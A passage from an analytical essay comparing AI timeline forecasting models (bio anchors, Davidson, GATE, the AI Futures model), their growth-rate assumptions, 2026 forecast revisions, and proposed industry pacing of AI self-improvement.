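The strength of the feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its stages. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency brings 1% more labour, labour accounts for half of research effort, and λ/β is 1.5. The product is 1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so growth fades unless compute or staff keep growing, even though λ/β is above 1. If labour accounted for 80% of effort, the product would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

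Anthropic's speed-up is some evidence for feedback even if AI didn't cause it. If progress became faster without much more research effort, because RL opened up a supply of easy gains, then effort was more productive than Davidson had thought, so someone who doubts the first stage should be more optimistic about the third. But easy gains can run out, so this is weaker evidence about the long-run value of λ/β than about its recent value.

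Even strong feedback might speed up progress in only some abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the possibility that AI improves rapidly at optimising algorithms but much more slowly at other economically valuable work. In that case, the index scores would rise quickly while a milestone defined by the wider economy stayed years away.

Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never leads to lasting acceleration. The next table counts from the end of 2026 and assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2027. After that, the pace either stays the same, doubles once, or rises gradually in a self-sustaining way, with each horizon doubling taking 13% less time than the one before, as when λ/β was 1.5. Twenty doublings from 16 hours would take the horizon to roughly 8,000 years of one person's work.

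| After the end of 2027 | Years to 7 doublings | Years to 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Pace stays the same | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Pace doubles once | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Pace keeps accelerating | 1.9 | 2.9 |

A one-off doubling brings the nearer milestone forward more than gradual acceleration does, because the gradual gains haven't had time to build up. For the distant milestone, gradual acceleration has the larger effect. Someone forecasting when AI will handle year-long projects can therefore focus on the size of the immediate speed-up without settling whether acceleration is self-sustaining, but someone forecasting superintelligence has to address that question.

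## How full timeline models treat the rate

A full timeline model sets a threshold, calculates how fast developers are approaching it, and often lets AI's own research change that speed. Forecasters have built several since 2020. Their dates for roughly comparable milestones range from 2027 to the 2050s, and much of the difference comes from the rates they assumed.

### Thresholds measured in compute

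Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors treated compute as the main bottleneck to progress, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the framework. The report forecast the arrival of AI with at least as much impact as the industrial revolution. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky focuses on a more specific milestone, AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

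Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. The largest, about 10⁴⁵ operations, counted the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The average was roughly twelve factors of ten above the 10²³ or so operations used to train GPT-3, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the forecast.

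Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The actual figure, calculated from Epoch AI's data, was 10.7-fold. At constant rates, twelve factors of ten take

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, the threshold arrives around 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. This is only a rough version of Cotra's calculation, whose median is reported as 2050 in some accounts and 2053 in others.

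Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, when it actually tripled each year. Cotra based this mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, but assumed slower progress because a transformative system would be harder to optimise for than a simple benchmark. The report said that Cotra had spent less time on this input than on any other. Correcting it alone raises the growth of effective compute to about 8.3-fold a year and cuts the wait to 13 years.

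A faster rate also makes the forecast date less sensitive to the threshold. If the true threshold is a thousand times higher than assumed, the date is 5.4 years later at Cotra's rate and 2.9 years later at the corrected rate.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) uses scaling laws, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing a judge couldn't tell from a person's over the length of a scientific paper. Such a model could presumably do the work that produces those papers. The estimate is an upper bound, because AI might transform the economy without imitating people so closely.

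The reducible loss is the average evidence per token available to an ideal judge trying to tell a model's text from human text. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats, so an ideal judge would reach odds of ten to one (2.3 nats) after about 15 tokens. For a 10,000-token paper to pass as human-written, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.00023 nats, which takes about 5 × 10³⁹ operations. If human judges need 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, about 10³⁰ operations are enough. At 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, that assumption makes the forecast date nine years earlier. Users of Epoch AI's interactive version set their own growth rates for spending, chips and algorithms.

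### Letting the rate respond to AI

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) kept a compute threshold like Cotra's but added feedback from AI to AI research. It divides research on software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises. A key input is the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of the tasks and automating all of them. If the gap is small, AI's contribution to research grows quickly.

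Adding the feedback loop brought the model's median forward by about ten years, to 2040 or 2043, but the growth rates it started from were still too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, the date moved to 2030 when John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the model in 2025. Correcting the rates therefore moved the date about as much as adding the feedback loop had.

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) adds a model of the economy, in which investment in compute depends on what AI is expected to earn. In the earlier models, the forecaster chooses the path of spending. Automation in *GATE* raises output, which helps pay for more chips. Adjustment costs slow this process by making a sudden expansion more expensive than a gradual one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports that *GATE* gives 2034 for AGI with its median settings.

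The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its own model in that post in December 2025. The model uses METR's benchmark instead of the brain as its reference point. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI developer's coding. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete too, and then AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task.

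To find the compute required for an automated coder, the forecaster picks a time horizon that would be long enough and extends METR's 80% trend until it gets there. As effective compute approaches that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. The extra coding labour combines with compute for experiments, and the model multiplies the result by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. This gives research effort, RE, which improves software efficiency, S:

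dS/dt = S^(1−β)·RE

As in the research-output equation, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Coding labour can only partly replace experiments. The modellers' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from twofold to 201-fold, which is compatible with almost every view of how severe the compute bottleneck is.

Once AI does all the research, the rate depends mostly on research taste. If taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, improvements in taste alone keep shortening the time to the next doubling. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, but the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

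| Model | Milestone | Growth assumed | What changes the rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Impact of the industrial revolution | Effective compute 3.6-fold a year, including 1.3-fold from algorithms | No feedback from AI research | 2050 or 2053 |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Long texts that pass as human | Set by the user | The user's growth paths | Depends on settings |
| Davidson (2023) | AI can do all the tasks | Close to Cotra's | AI research speeds it up, harder ideas slow it | 2040 or 2043 |
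| GATE (2025) | AGI | Investment calculated within the model | Reinvested output speeds it up, adjustment costs slow it | 2034 |
| AI Futures (December 2025) | Automated coder | Horizon doubles every 5.5 months at first | AI research and ever-easier doublings speed it up, slower growth of compute and staff slows it | 2029 (Kokotajlo's settings), late 2030 (Lifland's) |

Both forecasters then set their own medians later than the model's. Daniel Kokotajlo added a year, and Lifland chose mid-2032 to allow for modelling mistakes and data shortages.

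The model also produced much later dates than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. With median settings, the arrival of a superhuman coder, a more demanding version of the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of the five-year delay came from new estimates of the time-horizon trend and similar inputs, another from slower growth in compute and staff, and a third from counting experiments as an input. The other two came from giving early AI assistance a smaller effect. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

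### A year of revisions

The model's dates depend most on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The AI Futures Project thinks it should be, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Leaving out everything else in the model, the table shows how many years it would take to reach three thresholds, starting from an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, about the level at the end of 2025. In the last two columns, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

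| 80% horizon required | 5.5 months, constant | 4 months, constant | 5.5 months, shrinking | 4 months, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 working years | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 130 working years | 8.7 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Lifland estimated the required horizon at about 130 years, which commenters on the model called excessive. If every doubling takes the same time, requiring 130 years instead of one delays the forecast by more than three years at the slower pace. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the delay is about eight months, so the choice of threshold matters much less.

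In the full model, switching Kokotajlo's settings to a constant doubling time moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the threshold from three years to one. In the table, these changes bring the date forward by 1.1 years if each doubling takes less time than the last, and almost all of that shift comes from the shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo's published median moved a little further, from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Lifland cut the doubling time less, to 4.5 months, and Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had added results for three new models, which continued the fast trend.

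In August the group added two ways to set the threshold that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which Lifland and colleagues prefer, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to an automated coder = d·log₂((U\* − 1)/(U − 1))

U is today's uplift, U\* is the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated U at 2, U\* at 20 and d at 5. These estimates require 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and give a date of May 2028.

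Today's uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated it at fourfold on average in April, while a METR study found 1.04- to 1.2-fold and warned that its figures were probably too low. Starting from 1.2-fold instead of twofold delays the forecast date by a year. The doubling time matters about as much. Staff estimates had risen from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months, or about 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

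All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. I am cautious about this agreement because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

The forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, with a 90th percentile of April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 90th percentile of October 2070.

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The figure fits METR's two main estimates, that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model run, Kokotajlo's, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

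All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Several simple extrapolations support the new date. Extending the recent growth of research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Staff reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. Among the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

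Filtering simulations this way treats the 1.7 as accurate, although it is very uncertain. With AI's share held at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its speed-up is 1.4. A surprise this large could mean that the model was too slow, that the estimate is too high, or some of both, but the filter only allows for the model being too slow. The group hasn't settled on why its model was wrong.

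Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that forecasters should have updated months earlier instead of reacting so strongly to one report.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend alone implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra went a little higher in case the recent, faster pace was real. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. By November, models had reportedly reached a time horizon of a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, the January median was too low, but the revised guess may prove too high.

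Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a much wider set of forecasts with the following 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
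| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

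Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who most underestimated AI progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and Todd finds that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his own early forecasts. He often predicted a rate between the old trend and the faster trend seen since 2024, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He also judged progress in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

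This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the pre-2024 rate without giving a cause. But it covers only one 18-month period, and most of the misses happened because the same fast trend continued, so they don't amount to many independent failures. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which matters for any milestone defined by economic effects. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities are reliable.

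*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models by fitting them to the earlier models and predicting the benchmark scores of later ones. The best method used a straight line to predict a general capability score from release date, then an S-curve to predict each benchmark score from that general score. Its typical error on frontier models was 8 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when it used training compute instead of release date.

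Release date probably does better because it reflects improvements in both compute and algorithms. For the same reason, a forecast based on dates can't anticipate a change in either. It assumes the combined rate will stay the same, which works well for a year but doesn't help predict whether compute growth will slow in 2029.

### The case for later dates

Naam makes the best recent argument for longer timelines. He accepts the benchmark trends but denies that they measure the distance to the milestone. He puts the frontier's 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours on the benchmark scale. Dividing this by 33, his ratio for OpenAI's own models, leaves about 49 minutes of real work. A horizon of one working year is 6.2 doublings from 26.7 hours, so models would reach it in mid-2028 at 3.6 months per doubling. It is 11.3 doublings from 49 minutes, so models would reach it in early 2030 at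 the same pace, or in spring 2033 at seven months per doubling.

One weakness of the calculation is that its one-year threshold was chosen for benchmark tasks. One commenter on the AI Futures Model suggested that forecasters may set the threshold so high partly to allow for the messiness of real work. An AI that could reliably do a month of messy work might already replace most programmers, so a forecast that uses Naam's horizons needs a lower threshold. The slow growth he found at OpenAI would matter more, if it lasts, because changing the threshold can't make up for a slower rate.

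Research judgement, or taste, is a more serious problem for the 2027 dates. In the median simulation that matches METR's speed-up, AI has the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Yet when METR asked public models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. That was one kind of research task, and Anthropic's unreleased models may do better. Another commenter on the AI Futures Model interprets earlier experiments as showing that models could already choose research ideas about as well as a PhD student. But the milestone requires taste equal to the best human researcher's, and nobody has measured how fast models are approaching that level.

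Compute could also become the limit on research after coding is automated. Davidson always considered this the most plausible kind of bottleneck, and the recent speed-up doesn't rule it out. In that case, a slowdown in chip growth at the end of the decade would come just when research depended most on experiments.

Together these arguments justify a substantial chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the 2030s. They are a less convincing case against an automated coder before 2030, because models have improved fastest at coding, where a program can most easily check their work.

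### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project assumes in its August forecasts that companies go as fast as technically feasible, and in its November forecasts that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Other models mostly leave the condition unstated. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 at full speed, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

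The condition began to matter in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

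Amodei announced specific steps on 30 November, alongside *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving over 100 staff to safety work. Pretraining will now start in January 2027, and Amodei wants a legal limit of 60 to 90 days on AI self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

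OpenAI joined the call for pacing the same day but committed to no concrete measures, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

The 14-day wait will have little effect on dates at first, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait delays progress by 2.3 days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If the new model makes research twice as fast, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore delays progress most when AI is improving itself quickly, which is when Amodei wants it to apply. A 90-day wait could slow that feedback loop considerably if each generation would otherwise take only a month or two.

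The six-week postponement is a one-time delay equal to about 0.4 of a doubling at METR's recent pace. It delays the frontier only if Anthropic would have been in the lead and no competitor uses the time to overtake it. A legal limit on every developer would keep competitors from using the delay this way, if someone could check compliance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles for legislation that include outside evaluators working inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
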